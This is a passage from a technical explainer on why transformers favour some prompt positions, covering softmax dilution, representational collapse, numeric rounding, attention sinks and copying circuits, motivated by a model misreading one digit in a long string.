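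The rank correlation is a weak test of the formula. Any curve that falls steadily and jumps at the last token would put the positions in the same order, whether it falls logarithmically or in a straight line. The small distance between the profiles is more informative, although λ is a fitted parameter. The data do rule out a large λ, because the highest point of the measured profile was about 100 times the lowest, whereas the formula gives a ratio of about a billion at λ = 0.5.

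In the pretrained version, both ends still had more influence than the middle, and the ratio between the highest and lowest points had grown to about 1,000. The right arm had widened from a spike at one token to a high region covering the last 10 to 15 per cent of the prompt, or 200 to 300 tokens. The residual path of the final token cannot cause this widening, so training must have directed attention to recent text.

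Chowdhury also trained a fresh copy for 100 steps on windows from 50 documents. Local peaks appeared within about 50 steps, and the middle fell further behind the final token. The run used one window per step, so it covers only the very beginning of training.

The measurements on trained networks have another problem. To save time, Chowdhury takes the gradient of the sum of all logits. This sum measures only the part of the output that has no effect on the prediction, since adding the same amount to every logit changes the sum without changing the probabilities. If a token raises the logit of "0" by 5 and lowers that of "1" by 5, the sum misses its effect entirely. This does little harm in an untrained network, because the theory gives every direction in the output the same profile. Training can make the profiles differ, so the comparison before and after training needs repeating with a target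 such as a logit difference.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length, may also make transformers favour later tokens. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, study the attention scores in the second layer of a simplified network. According to a summary by Herasimchyk and colleagues, they find that normalisation makes these scores favour recent tokens, even when the network has residual paths.

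Suppose the token embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1. After one layer of uniform attention without a residual path, position j holds the average of the first j embeddings. The dot product between the averages at position i and an earlier position j is 1/i for every j, so a second layer that scores tokens by these dot products would score all earlier positions equally.

But an average of many unrelated vectors is short, with a length of 1/√j at position j. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 turns the dot product between a query at position i and an earlier token at position j into √(j/i). For a query at position 100, the score is 0.1 for the first token, 0.5 for the 25th and 0.9 for the 81st. If the layer adds the average to the token's own embedding, as a residual path does, the preference for later tokens is weaker, and a late token's score is at most twice that of the first.

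The calculation assumes that, with the query and key matrices used, similarity raises attention scores. If similarity lowered them, the same rescaling would favour early tokens, and if the matrices were random and unrelated, as in Chowdhury's untrained networks, there would be no preference on average. The calculation also covers only attention scores in one layer, not influence on the output. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not model normalisation as a separate effect, yet their content-free rollout fits ALiBi models well. This suggests that the effect is not needed to predict the average profile of those models, though it may still contribute to attention patterns in other models.

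### Architecture or training?

Chowdhury calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument "partially circular" because they claim an architectural cause but measure λ in trained networks. This objection combines two questions that have different answers.

The procedure is not a circular test of the rollout, because Herasimchyk and colleagues compute λ from the lengths of vectors in the forward pass and the influence profile from gradients. The rollout's prediction could therefore have disagreed with the gradient profile, as it did with λ = 1/2. The rescaling experiment is a stronger test because it checks predictions made before the changes were observed.

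The objection has merit as an argument about causes. Training determines the size of the attention outputs, and therefore λ. If training on different text produced larger values of λ, the same architecture would favour early tokens more strongly. The good fit shows that a few dozen numbers per model can predict its average profile, and for the ALiBi models these numbers contain no information about which tokens attend to which. But the fit does not show that the architecture determines the numbers.

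Chowdhury's approach has the opposite weakness. A profile that exists before training must come from the architecture, but the profile after training may have a similar shape for other reasons. The change from a one-token spike to a region of several hundred tokens suggests that at least the trained model's preference for late tokens is largely learned. Training on text favors this preference because recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

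Chowdhury argues that the initial shape persists because the middle positions receive weaker gradients and so learn more slowly. This explanation leaves out that a language model learns to predict from every position at once. In a 2,048-token text, the 1,000th token is in the middle when the model makes its last prediction, but it is the most recent token when the model predicts the 1,001st, and the model uses the same weights for both predictions.

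Herasimchyk and colleagues also cite evidence that position preferences persist when the words of a text are scrambled. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measures the importance of each position at each layer and finds profiles that are stable across texts. This stability shows that the preference comes from the model rather than a particular text. It does not show whether the preference comes from architecture or training, because the trained weights are also the same for every text.

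*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) proves that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same next-token predictions must have similar input-output derivatives. The theorem does not refer to masks or residual paths. If a transformer and a recurrent network were both smooth enough and made nearly the same predictions, their influence profiles would have to be similar, even though information takes different routes through them. On this view, the architecture can affect the profile only by affecting the predictions.

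Their measurements support the general idea. In 67 models, they calculated the attention each token in a document received, averaged over all heads and later positions. A model's values had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, but only 0.02 with the consensus on a different document. These attention values also tracked the derivatives. Derivatives from Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention, matched the attention values about as well as a transformer's derivatives did.

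However, Maiorca and colleagues removed the average effect of position before comparing models, to study the effect of content. The correlations therefore show that the same words matter across models, not that early and late positions have the same influence in each. Comparing the raw profiles of a transformer and a recurrent model trained on the same text would test whether the effect of position is also shared. If the profiles matched, the text would be the more likely cause of their shape. If only the transformer's profile were U-shaped, the more likely cause would be the causal mask and residual path.

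### Flattening the profile

If λ and the mask shape the influence profile, a developer might try to correct it during training. Huan and Yuan propose adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as the profile departs from a target, such as a flat line. The penalty requires derivatives of gradients, so training with it takes more computation than ordinary training. They also propose giving more weight in the loss to positions with too little influence. In small simulations, each method changed the quantity it directly controls, but reweighting positions did not always reduce the gap in influence between the middle and the ends.

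The penalty also changes what the model learns. Because training no longer minimises prediction error alone, the model will generally predict slightly worse, unless the best predictor already has the target profile. Huan and Yuan recommend choosing a target profile that suits the task, and for the digit question that profile would not be flat.

### The last digit

The residual path preserves the influence of the prompt's final token, but not that of the string's last digit, whose information has to pass through attention at least once. In the untrained network with λ = 0.1, the last digit has a share of 0.07 per cent, close to the lowest in the profile. The token with the largest share is only 30 positions later.

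The residual path still helps the last digit indirectly. When the walk takes one attention step and stays in place in all other layers, uniform attention gives every token the same chance. These one-step paths make up most of the last digit's share at λ = 0.1. They narrow the first digit's lead to a factor of 24, compared with about 1,760 after only three layers without residual paths.

In a trained model, the last digit should have more influence than the first. If the high region at the end covers 200 to 300 tokens, as in the pretrained Qwen2, or even only the last 10 per cent of a 335-token prompt, it includes the last digit and excludes the first. The average profile would then favour the last digit, which is the one Gemini 1.5 misreported. Gemini's profile is unknown and may differ, but the profiles measured in other trained models don't suggest that a digit so close to the end would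 be hard to read. But those profiles are averages over ordinary text, in which neighbouring tokens differ, whereas the digit in the experiment followed 299 identical ones.

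## Why is one digit hard to see in a long run of identical tokens?

Attention weights at one position sum to 1, so every extra token reduces the weight left for the others. In a string of 299 ones and a single 0, the 0 may get a weight of about 1/300, which is small enough for a common 16-bit number format to round away. This dilution can make a lone digit hard to read, but it affects the first digit of a string as much as the last, so it can't explain on its own why Gemini 1.5 did better on the first.

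### Softmax dilution

Suppose an attention head searches for the 0 and gives it a score that is higher by δ than the score of each of the other n − 1 tokens. The softmax formula then gives the 0 a weight of

A = exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1)

If δ stays the same while the string grows, the weight eventually falls as 1/n. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that δ can't keep growing with the length in an ordinary transformer. The vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings lie in a bounded region. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay in a bounded region, and the small networks between attention layers are continuous, so their outputs stay bounded too. Queries, keys and scores therefore have limits that don't depend on n. If δ is the spread between the highest and lowest scores, every weight lies between exp(−δ)/n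 and exp(δ)/n.

How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 in the heads of Gemma 2B, with an average of 5.69, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The table shows the weight one token would get in the best case, when all other tokens have the lowest score.

| Spread δ | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform attention) | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
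| 2.28 (narrowest head) | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 5.69 (average) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 14.78 (widest head) | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

At 300 tokens, an average head could still put half its attention on the right digit, and the widest head could put nearly all of it there. The theorem guarantees that attention eventually becomes diluted, but it doesn't imply failure at the length where Gemini's errors began.

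Picking one token out of a long run of similar ones is harder than the table suggests, because a large spread in scores helps only if it separates the target from its competitors. A head that responds to digits in general gives all 300 digits about the same score. Each digit then gets at most about 1/300 of the attention, however low the other tokens score.

Veličković and colleagues tested dilution by training a network with a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 numbers and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent with 16 numbers, 81.3 per cent with 256, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384, which is close to guessing. The attention weights spread out as the sets grew. Dilution is probably not the only cause of the drop in accuracy, because the comparison also gets harder. The numbers were random values between 0 and 1, so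 the average gap between the two largest shrinks from 1/17 with 16 numbers to 1/16,385 with 16,384.

### Keeping attention sharp

One remedy is to divide all the scores by a temperature below 1, which widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the average head in the table would give its target a weight of 0.997 at 300 tokens instead of 0.50. But if the wrong token has the highest score, which happens more often on long inputs, a lower temperature makes the mistake worse. Veličković and colleagues therefore adapt the temperature to how spread out each head's attention is. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on 1,024 numbers from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent. Gemma 2B models fine-tuned with the adaptive temperature also did better on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. The researchers call the method ad hoc because it only postpones the dilution.

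Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of n has a stronger effect in theory. In the formula, exp(δ) becomes n^δ, so the weight rises with length for any δ above 1. With δ = 1.5, the weight is 0.95 at 300 tokens and 0.98 at 3,000. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) treats temperature scaling, layer normalisation and unbounded positional encodings as ways around the limits of softmax.

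Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight that doesn't depend on the other tokens, so a longer string no longer lowers the weight of the 0. Together, the ones can still outweigh it. If the 0 gets a weight of 0.9 and each of the 299 ones gets 0.01, the ones have a combined weight of 2.99. Selective attention removes unneeded tokens, and a sliding window limits how many tokens each position can attend to in one layer.

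### The representational-collapse theorem

Barbero and colleagues use dilution, which concerns the weight of one token, to prove a result about whole prompts that they call representational collapse. If two sequences are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final representations become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer.

The proof compares the last position of each sequence.

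1. Both positions hold the token a, so their old vectors are equal and the residual path adds no difference.
2. The extra a in the longer sequence receives some attention, but its weight tends to zero as n grows.
3. The last position of the longer sequence is one place further from every earlier token. If positional information fades with distance, this shift hardly changes most of the scores, so the weights on the shared tokens converge too.
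4. The two attention outputs are now close. The rest of the layer is continuous, so its outputs are also close, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

The theorem assumes bounded vectors, a repeated last token and positional information that fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues show why the third condition matters. If position makes one sequence's scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other's alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, the absolute differences between their attention weights add up to 0.92, out of a possible 2, at any length. RoPE does not always fade with distance, so the theorem does not strictly cover models that use it. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for those models.

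Representational collapse makes the representations of two different inputs more alike as the inputs get longer. It differs from over-smoothing, in which tokens within one input become more alike as layers accumulate. Lee describes over-smoothing as the convergence of all the representations in a network to a common vector after repeated mixing.

### Measurements in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B how many ones a sequence contained and compared its last-layer vectors for two sequences, one of which had an extra 1. When the sequences were all ones, the difference between the vectors was already near machine precision at about 50 digits. When the sequences were random digits ending in either one or two ones, the difference also shrank with length, but more slowly.

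A single layer of uniform attention shows why an extra digit is harder to see among identical digits than in a varied string. Averaging any number of identical vectors gives the same vector, so the output depends on the number of ones only through their share of the prompt. With ten words before the digits, that share is n/(n + 10), and one more digit changes it by 10 / ((n + 10)(n + 11)). At 50 digits this change is 0.003, and it falls as 1/n². In a varied string of the same length, the extra 1 has a weight of 1/61, or 0.016, and it changes the mix of digits by an amount that falls only as 1/n.

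Barbero and colleagues suggest a simple remedy: adding other tokens to the sequence. They asked Gemma to copy a long number made of ones and found that commas after every third digit kept the representations well apart. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because an extra 1 turns "111,111" into "111,111,1", which puts the last digit directly after a comma. A stricter test would add a whole group, so that both strings end in "111". The experiment also measured only internal vectors, so it doesn't show that commas made the copies more accurate.

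Commas add 99 tokens to a string of 300 digits, so under uniform attention each digit gets less weight, which is a disadvantage when the task is to name the last one. The commas could still help a trained model if it uses them to keep track of position.

To check other positional encodings, Barbero and colleagues simulated a single untrained layer with random queries, keys and values. The last token's representation converged at similar lengths with ALiBi, RoPE, absolute encodings and no encoding. But the ALiBi result can't hold for every slope. With a slope of 1/2 and otherwise equal scores, the current token keeps a weight of 0.39 however long the sequence is. Repeating the token raises its combined weight to 0.63, and in a varied sequence this difference doesn't shrink as the sequence grows. The simulation used one head, so it tested only one slope.

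### When rounding removes a digit

Many language models store numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding a positive number smaller than 0.0039 to 1 gives 1 again. In a string of 300 digits under uniform attention, swapping the last 1 for a 0 changes the weighted average by 1/300, or 0.0033, times the difference between the two digits' value vectors. If those vectors differ by 1 in some entry and the swap raises that entry of the average from 1 to 1.0033, bf16 rounds it back to 1.

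The same change is preserved if it falls on an entry close to zero, because bf16 can store 0.0033 itself with good relative precision. A network could therefore preserve the digit by storing it in entries where the other tokens contribute almost nothing, and layer normalisation could then enlarge it. If a vector has d entries, all zero except for one 1/n and one −1/n, normalisation turns those two into √(d/2) and −√(d/2) for any n (if we ignore the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero).

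Real systems also often add numbers at higher precision than they store them. With 32-bit sums, the contribution of the 0 is not lost while the hardware adds 300 terms, and rounding happens only when it converts the result to 16 bits. If the system also kept the result in 32 bits, a change of 1/n next to a value of 1 would disappear only at about 17 million tokens. The length at which rounding matters therefore depends on implementation details, which are not public for Gemini 1.5.

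Barbero and colleagues warn that quantisation, which converts a model to a less precise number format to make it faster, should cause collapse at shorter lengths. An 8-bit format with four significant binary digits would round away changes smaller than about 0.06 next to a value of 1, so a weight of 1/n could disappear at 16 tokens. This applies to models that use such a format for their internal vectors, but many quantised models compress only their parameters and still compute in 16 bits.

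Dilution can also cause a wrong answer without rounding. Suppose the 0 would raise the margin for "0" over "1" by 3 if it received all the attention, and its effect is proportional to its attention weight. At a weight of 1/300, it raises the margin by only 0.01, so a slight preference for "1" from the rest of the prompt is enough to change the answer.

### Does dilution favour the first digit?

The collapse theorem compares a sequence with a longer one that ends in the same token, but the digit task requires the model to distinguish 1...10 from 1...11, which have the same length and end in different tokens. At the last digit, the residual path carries a 0 in one case and a 1 in the other, so the two vectors need not converge. Veličković and colleagues sketch an argument that dilution makes a final odd token indistinguishable even in a deep network with residual paths. This is hard to reconcile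 with the proof by Barbero and colleagues, which requires the last token to be repeated because the residual path could otherwise keep the representations apart.

In the actual prompt, though, a question follows the digits, and its tokens are the same in both cases. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a result that fits this situation better. If two inputs of length n differ in one token before the last, their final representations at the last token differ by at most a constant divided by n. The bound shrinks as 1/n at every position except the changed one, because no position can give the changed token more than a constant divided by n of its attention. The digit can therefore remain readable at its own position while very little information about it reaches the question tokens.

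Hahn's bound is the same for a change to the first digit and a change to the last. This is what we should expect from direct dilution, since in one layer of uniform attention every token has the same weight. His proof lets all positions attend to one another, however, and a causal mask makes a difference. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that in a causal transformer with RoPE and residual paths, changing one token before the last moves the final representation by at most

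C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the network but not on the length. They also show that this rate is the best possible, using a network with uniform attention and a change to the first token. With two such layers, the first token's share of the output is roughly ln(n)/n, and each further layer adds another logarithm.

The logarithms come from indirect routes through later tokens. The last digit is followed only by the 30 tokens of the question, so these routes account for the difference between the two ends of the run. Dilution determines how much each route contributes.

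None of these bounds implies that a model must fail at 300 digits. For 24 layers, the expression (ln n)^23 / n rises until n reaches about 10 billion, so it does not decline at ordinary prompt lengths. Hahn notes that for any fixed maximum length, some transformer performs the tasks he studied perfectly up to that length.

Dilution also doesn't explain one of the Gemini results. Under uniform attention, swapping the last digit changes the average by the same 1/n whether the other digits are all ones or alternate between 1 and 0, yet Gemini did better with alternating digits. A useful control would replace the 299 ones with 299 tokens of ordinary prose and ask for the only digit in the text. If length alone is the problem, accuracy should drop about as much with the prose as with the ones. A larger drop with the ones would make competition between similar tokens the more likely cause.

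## Does heavy attention to the first token mean that its content is used?

The dilution formulas describe a head that spreads its weight over the whole prompt. Many heads in trained models instead give most of their weight to the first token, even when it is a meaningless marker. Models can fail badly when they lose access to this token, called an attention sink, but they seem to need little of the information in it, so attention weights overstate what the first token contributes to an answer.

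### How researchers found attention sinks

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run models on endless streams of text. To save memory, they stored the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This worked until the first tokens of the text dropped out of memory, and then the predictions collapsed. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

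| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| first 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the book's opening tokens with four line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model needed some tokens at the start, but their content mattered little. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. If the first token has 0.8 of a head's weight and is then removed, every other token's weight grows fivefold, and later layers receive vectors unlike those they processed in training.

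However, replacing the first four tokens with line breaks is a weak test of whether their content is used. The opening tokens of a book help little in predicting a word 60,000 tokens later, so replacing them should do little harm even in a model that can use their content. Losing the opening altogether raised perplexity from 12 to 18 for Falcon-7B, but from 15 to 460 for MPT-7B.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures how many heads attend heavily to the first token. A head counts as having a sink if the attention that the first token receives, averaged over all positions in a 64-token text, exceeds 0.3. By this measure, 99 per cent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on the first token. With random tokens instead of natural text, 91 per cent still do.

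### Much attention, small value

A token with a large attention weight and a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Gu and colleagues found this combination for the first token in LLaMA3-8B.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector depends on nothing else in the prompt.
2. From an early layer on, a few entries of this vector become extremely large.
3. Normalisation preserves those entries and shrinks the rest, which gives the first token an unusual key and a short value vector.
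4. The key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. A dot product depends on this angle as well as on length, so the score is high even though the key is short.

They also tested whether the value matters. In small models with about 60 million parameters, they gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 per cent of heads, the first token stopped being one, and the models predicted text as well as before. When they instead gave the extra key a fixed value vector with a large norm, the sink moved back to the first token. Training apparently favours sinks that don't change a head's output much.

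In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token that opens the prompt. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

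### Do sinks limit mixing?

The same paper proposes that sinks keep deep models from mixing their tokens too much. If a sink takes 0.8 of the weight in every head, the other attention weights are a fifth of what they would be without it. A path with two attention steps between ordinary tokens then has 1/25 of the weight it would otherwise have, while the residual path is unchanged, so each token retains more of its own content.

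To test this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors changed at each position and layer, both with and without the beginning-of-sequence marker. Without the marker, the effect of the word change spread much more strongly through the network, and the attention patterns they plotted became smoother. This fits their account, but removing the marker also gives Gemma an input unlike its training data, which might make it more sensitive for other reasons. Replacing the marker with another token that still attracts the attention would be a useful control.

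They also predicted that larger models need stronger sinks, and results from the Llama 3.1 family fit this prediction. In its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, about 80 per cent of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The paper's introduction describes this as almost 80 per cent of the attention, but these heads alone guarantee only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Gu and colleagues found that sinks became more common with size in only one of the five model families they compared. But their lower threshold may hide a trend, since over 90 per cent of heads already pass it in the smaller Llama models. The Llama 3.1 models also differ in width and number of heads as well as depth, so we can't tell from them which of these strengthens the sinks.

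### What happens without the marker

Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters to see whether sinks depend on a special marker. Sinks formed regardless of how the training data included the marker, but always placing it first changed how the sinks formed. A model trained this way can come to rely on the marker, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing it at inference can then cause substantial damage. The same paper describes evidence that many heads specialised in sinks contribute little to the task. A developer may therefore be able to prune some of those heads, even if the marker has to stay.

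Other designs give heads a different way to contribute nothing to the output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate on the attention output that can close completely, which removes the reason for a sink. A simpler option is a learned sink parameter, which takes up attention without being a token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that such a parameter absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can also receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has a sink parameter.

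In Gu's small models, by contrast, the extra key replaced the first-token sink entirely. The results may differ because a key produces a different score for each query, whereas a single learned number is the same for all of them. The models also differ greatly in size and training, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

### Can a sink store information?

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink partly by its low information content. This definition can make the question look settled before anyone has measured the token's contribution. Other researchers disagree about whether the sink is a null position for heads that have nothing to attend to or a place where the model stores information to retrieve later. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the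 output.

In a decoder-only transformer, the causal mask rules out part of the second view. The first token can't attend to later positions, so if it is always the same marker, its vector at each layer is the same for every prompt and can't store the topic of a text or the digits in a list. A sink later in the sequence can store such information because it can attend to earlier tokens, and punctuation marks sometimes become sinks. In models that process images, a sink may also fall on part of the image, and an image encoder without a causal mask can give that part information from the whole image.

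A constant marker can still affect the output. If its value vector is short but not zero, it adds a fixed vector scaled by the attention it receives. That attention can also vary with the prompt, and the variation carries information about the other tokens. However, the querying position gets this information from elsewhere, not from the marker's content.

### Weighting attention by values

These findings affect any measurement based on attention. Suppose every head in a 24-layer network gives the first token 0.8 of its attention weight, and that token's value vector is zero. Attention rollout that weights the residual path and attention equally would attribute more than 99.999 per cent of the output to the first token, even though the heads copy none of its content.

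A simple correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. ALTI (aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions) goes further by comparing each token's contribution with the combined output.

1. Write a position's new vector as a sum with one term per token. The residual path counts towards the position's own term.
2. Subtract one term from the sum and record how much shorter the vector becomes. Length here means the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the vector becomes longer, record zero.
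3. Repeat for every term and scale the results to sum to 1.
4. Multiply the resulting tables for all layers, as attention rollout does with attention weights.

For example, suppose the residual path supplies (6, 0). The sink has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of (0, 0.5), and a digit has a weight of 0.2 and a value of (0, 10). The new vector is (6, 2.4), and its entries sum to 8.4. Without the sink's term they sum to 8, so the sink contributed 0.4.

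| | Attention weight | Reduction in length | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Digit | 0.2 | 2 | 24% |
| Current token | 0 | 6 | 71% |

The digit gets a quarter as much attention as the sink but contributes five times as much. ALTI can also miss a token's contribution. If the sink's value were (0, −0.5), removing its term would make the vector longer, so its ALTI score would be zero even though the term changed the result.

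Value-based methods also hold the attention weights fixed. They assign no share of the output to a sink that takes 80% of the attention but has a value of zero, even though removing it would multiply every other weight by five. That result is correct, because contributing content is a different effect from controlling how much other tokens contribute. Deleting the token measures both effects together. Replacing it with another token that attracts the same attention comes closer to isolating the effect of its content, as in the Llama-2 experiment with line breaks.

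Gradients mix the two effects as well, because a small change to the first token's embedding also changes its attention score. If the first token has 0.8 of the attention weight and its score rises by 0.1, the other tokens' combined weight falls from 0.2 to 0.184, so the head takes in 8 per cent less from them. The gradient at the first token can be large for this reason alone. A peak there in an influence profile therefore shows that the output is sensitive to the first token, but not that the model uses its content.

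### Is path geometry the true origin of sinks?

Chowdhury argues that the geometry of causal paths makes sinks inevitable, even before training makes use of them. Wu and colleagues also connect sinks to their theorem on collapse onto the first token. Both theories concern influence that accumulates over many layers, whereas a sink is an attention pattern within one layer, and the influence and the sink can each occur without the other.

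The first token can accumulate influence without being an attention sink. This happens in the untrained network that Chowdhury starts from, where attention is nearly flat. In a 64-token text, flat attention would give the first token an average of only 0.07 on Gu's measure, far below the threshold of 0.3 for a sink, yet its accumulated influence is already greater than that of the tokens in the middle. In the training runs by Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared only between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A strong sink can also have no content to accumulate, as with the extra key they added, whose value is zero.

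Several experiments changed the sinks while leaving the causal mask alone. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18 to 0.4 per cent. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the share rose to 30 per cent. The fixed sum therefore seems to matter more than softmax's inability to reduce a weight to zero and cut a connection, which is how Wu and colleagues explain the first token's dominance. A sigmoid can't reduce a weight to zero either.

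The training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, that token became the sink instead of the first token. Sinks can form even without a causal mask. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in diffusion language models, which generate text by repeated refinement and let tokens attend in both directions. In these models, the sinks often shift between steps and can appear anywhere in the text.

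The sink usually falls on the first token partly because every later position can attend to that token, and it can't pick up information from the rest of the prompt. Training can therefore easily turn it into a stable place for unneeded attention. The first token's greater influence at the start of training may also make it more likely to become the sink, though none of these experiments isolates that effect.

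### The first token is not the first item

In Gemini's digit task, the first digit came after the words "Consider the following sequence:" and probably after formatting markers. Attention to the first token can't supply that digit, because the token comes before it. A sink also doesn't favour the first digit over the last within a head, since it reduces both weights by the same factor. Strong first-token attention therefore doesn't explain why Gemini did better on the first digit.

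When a prompt has no marker and begins directly with the list, the first item may become the sink and acquire a short value vector, which could make its content harder to retrieve. Lee sees avoiding this as a benefit of dedicated sink tokens, which take the surplus attention that the real first token would otherwise receive. An experimenter could test the effect by adding a neutral token before the list and checking whether accuracy on the first item improves.

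A bare string of identical digits creates another problem because it can remove the sink on the first token. When Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B a text made of one repeated token, the share of heads with such a sink fell from 99 per cent to zero. With RoPE and a causal mask, averaging identical values gives the same value, so every copy ends up with the same vector as the first. The copies then attract attention equally, and none can act as the sink. The prompt given to Gemini began with ordinary words, so its ones were not copies of the first token. But simplifying the task to a run of ones, with no marker in front, would remove the sink.

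## What do learned copying circuits add?

The causal mask, the residual path and the softmax affect every token in a prompt, but training also produces attention heads with much more specific behaviour. The best-understood of these heads find a token by matching it with another, then copy one of its neighbours. Their success depends on which neighbour the task requires and how many tokens match, both of which are different from how early the token comes in the prompt.

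### Two circuits for one string

Suppose a model reads k 4 m 7 k 9 p 2, then the query m, and must return either the 7 to the right of the earlier m or the 4 to its left. Two attention heads in different layers are enough for either answer. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the next position, alongside the token already there.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
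|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | k | 4 | m | 7 | k | 9 | p | 2 | m |
| Stored previous token | – | k | 4 | m | 7 | k | 9 | p | 2 |

In the later layer, an induction head finds the right neighbour.

1. At position 9, the head forms a query that fits any position with a stored m.
2. Only position 4 has one, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The head copies that position's own token, 7, to position 9, and the model predicts 7.

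Veitsman and colleagues describe a mirror image of this head, the anti-induction head. It searches for a position whose own token is m, finds position 3, and copies the stored token, 4. Both heads use the same stored copies and need the same number of layers. Unlike the induction head, the anti-induction head has to skip its own position, 9, which also holds an m, or it will return the 2.

If the query is k instead, positions 2 and 6 both have a stored k, so an induction head gives them equal scores and supports 4 and 9 equally. The network needs some other way to choose between them.

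### First and last occurrences

The network can choose the first k by adding a step that marks the k at position 5 as a repeat before the previous-token head runs. Position 2 then stores "k, first occurrence" and position 6 stores "k, repeat", so the query can match position 2 alone. This doesn't work for the last k, because the mask prevents position 5 from attending to any k that follows.

Other methods might still work. To cover them, Veitsman and colleagues use C-RASP, the restricted programming language that serves as their yardstick. A C-RASP program runs at every position of a string at once. At each position, it can do the following:

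- check which token is there;
- look at a token a fixed distance back, such as the previous one;
- count how many positions so far have a certain property;
- add, subtract and compare the counts at that position.

A k is the first one if the number of earlier k's is zero, which a program can check at that k's own position. For the last k, the program could count two k's in total at the final position, and it could establish at position 5 that this k is the second. But to connect these facts it would have to compare a count at one position with a count at another, which C-RASP does not allow. The proof rules out all other programs too. Any program for the last occurrence could also recognise a certain pattern of letters, and earlier work had proved that no C-RASP program can do that. (The published program for the left neighbour of a first occurrence checks the wrong token of the pair, but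 moving the check to the query token repairs it.)

The theory predicts success on longer inputs when a program exists and failure when none does. The first prediction is a theorem, while the second is based on experiments. Even without a program, a large enough network can solve the task up to any fixed length.

A single head that adds a fixed bonus to the score of every match and subtracts ALiBi's distance penalty favours recent matches, but it has trouble finding the last one when that match is far away or when the matches are close together, depending on the penalty's slope. Suppose the bonus is 20. With the steepest slope, 1/2, a match gets 2.7 times the weight of another match two places further back. But the penalty cancels the bonus at a distance of 40 tokens, and beyond that, irrelevant tokens near the query get more weight than the match. With the gentlest slope, 1/256, the penalty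 doesn't cancel the bonus until 5,120 tokens, but the later of two matches two places apart gets only 0.8 per cent more weight than the earlier one.

### Recalling the latest value

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task equivalent to retrieving the token that follows the last occurrence of a given token. A flip-flop string alternates instructions with bits. The instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read), and the bit after r must equal the bit after the most recent w. The string w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r must therefore continue with 1.

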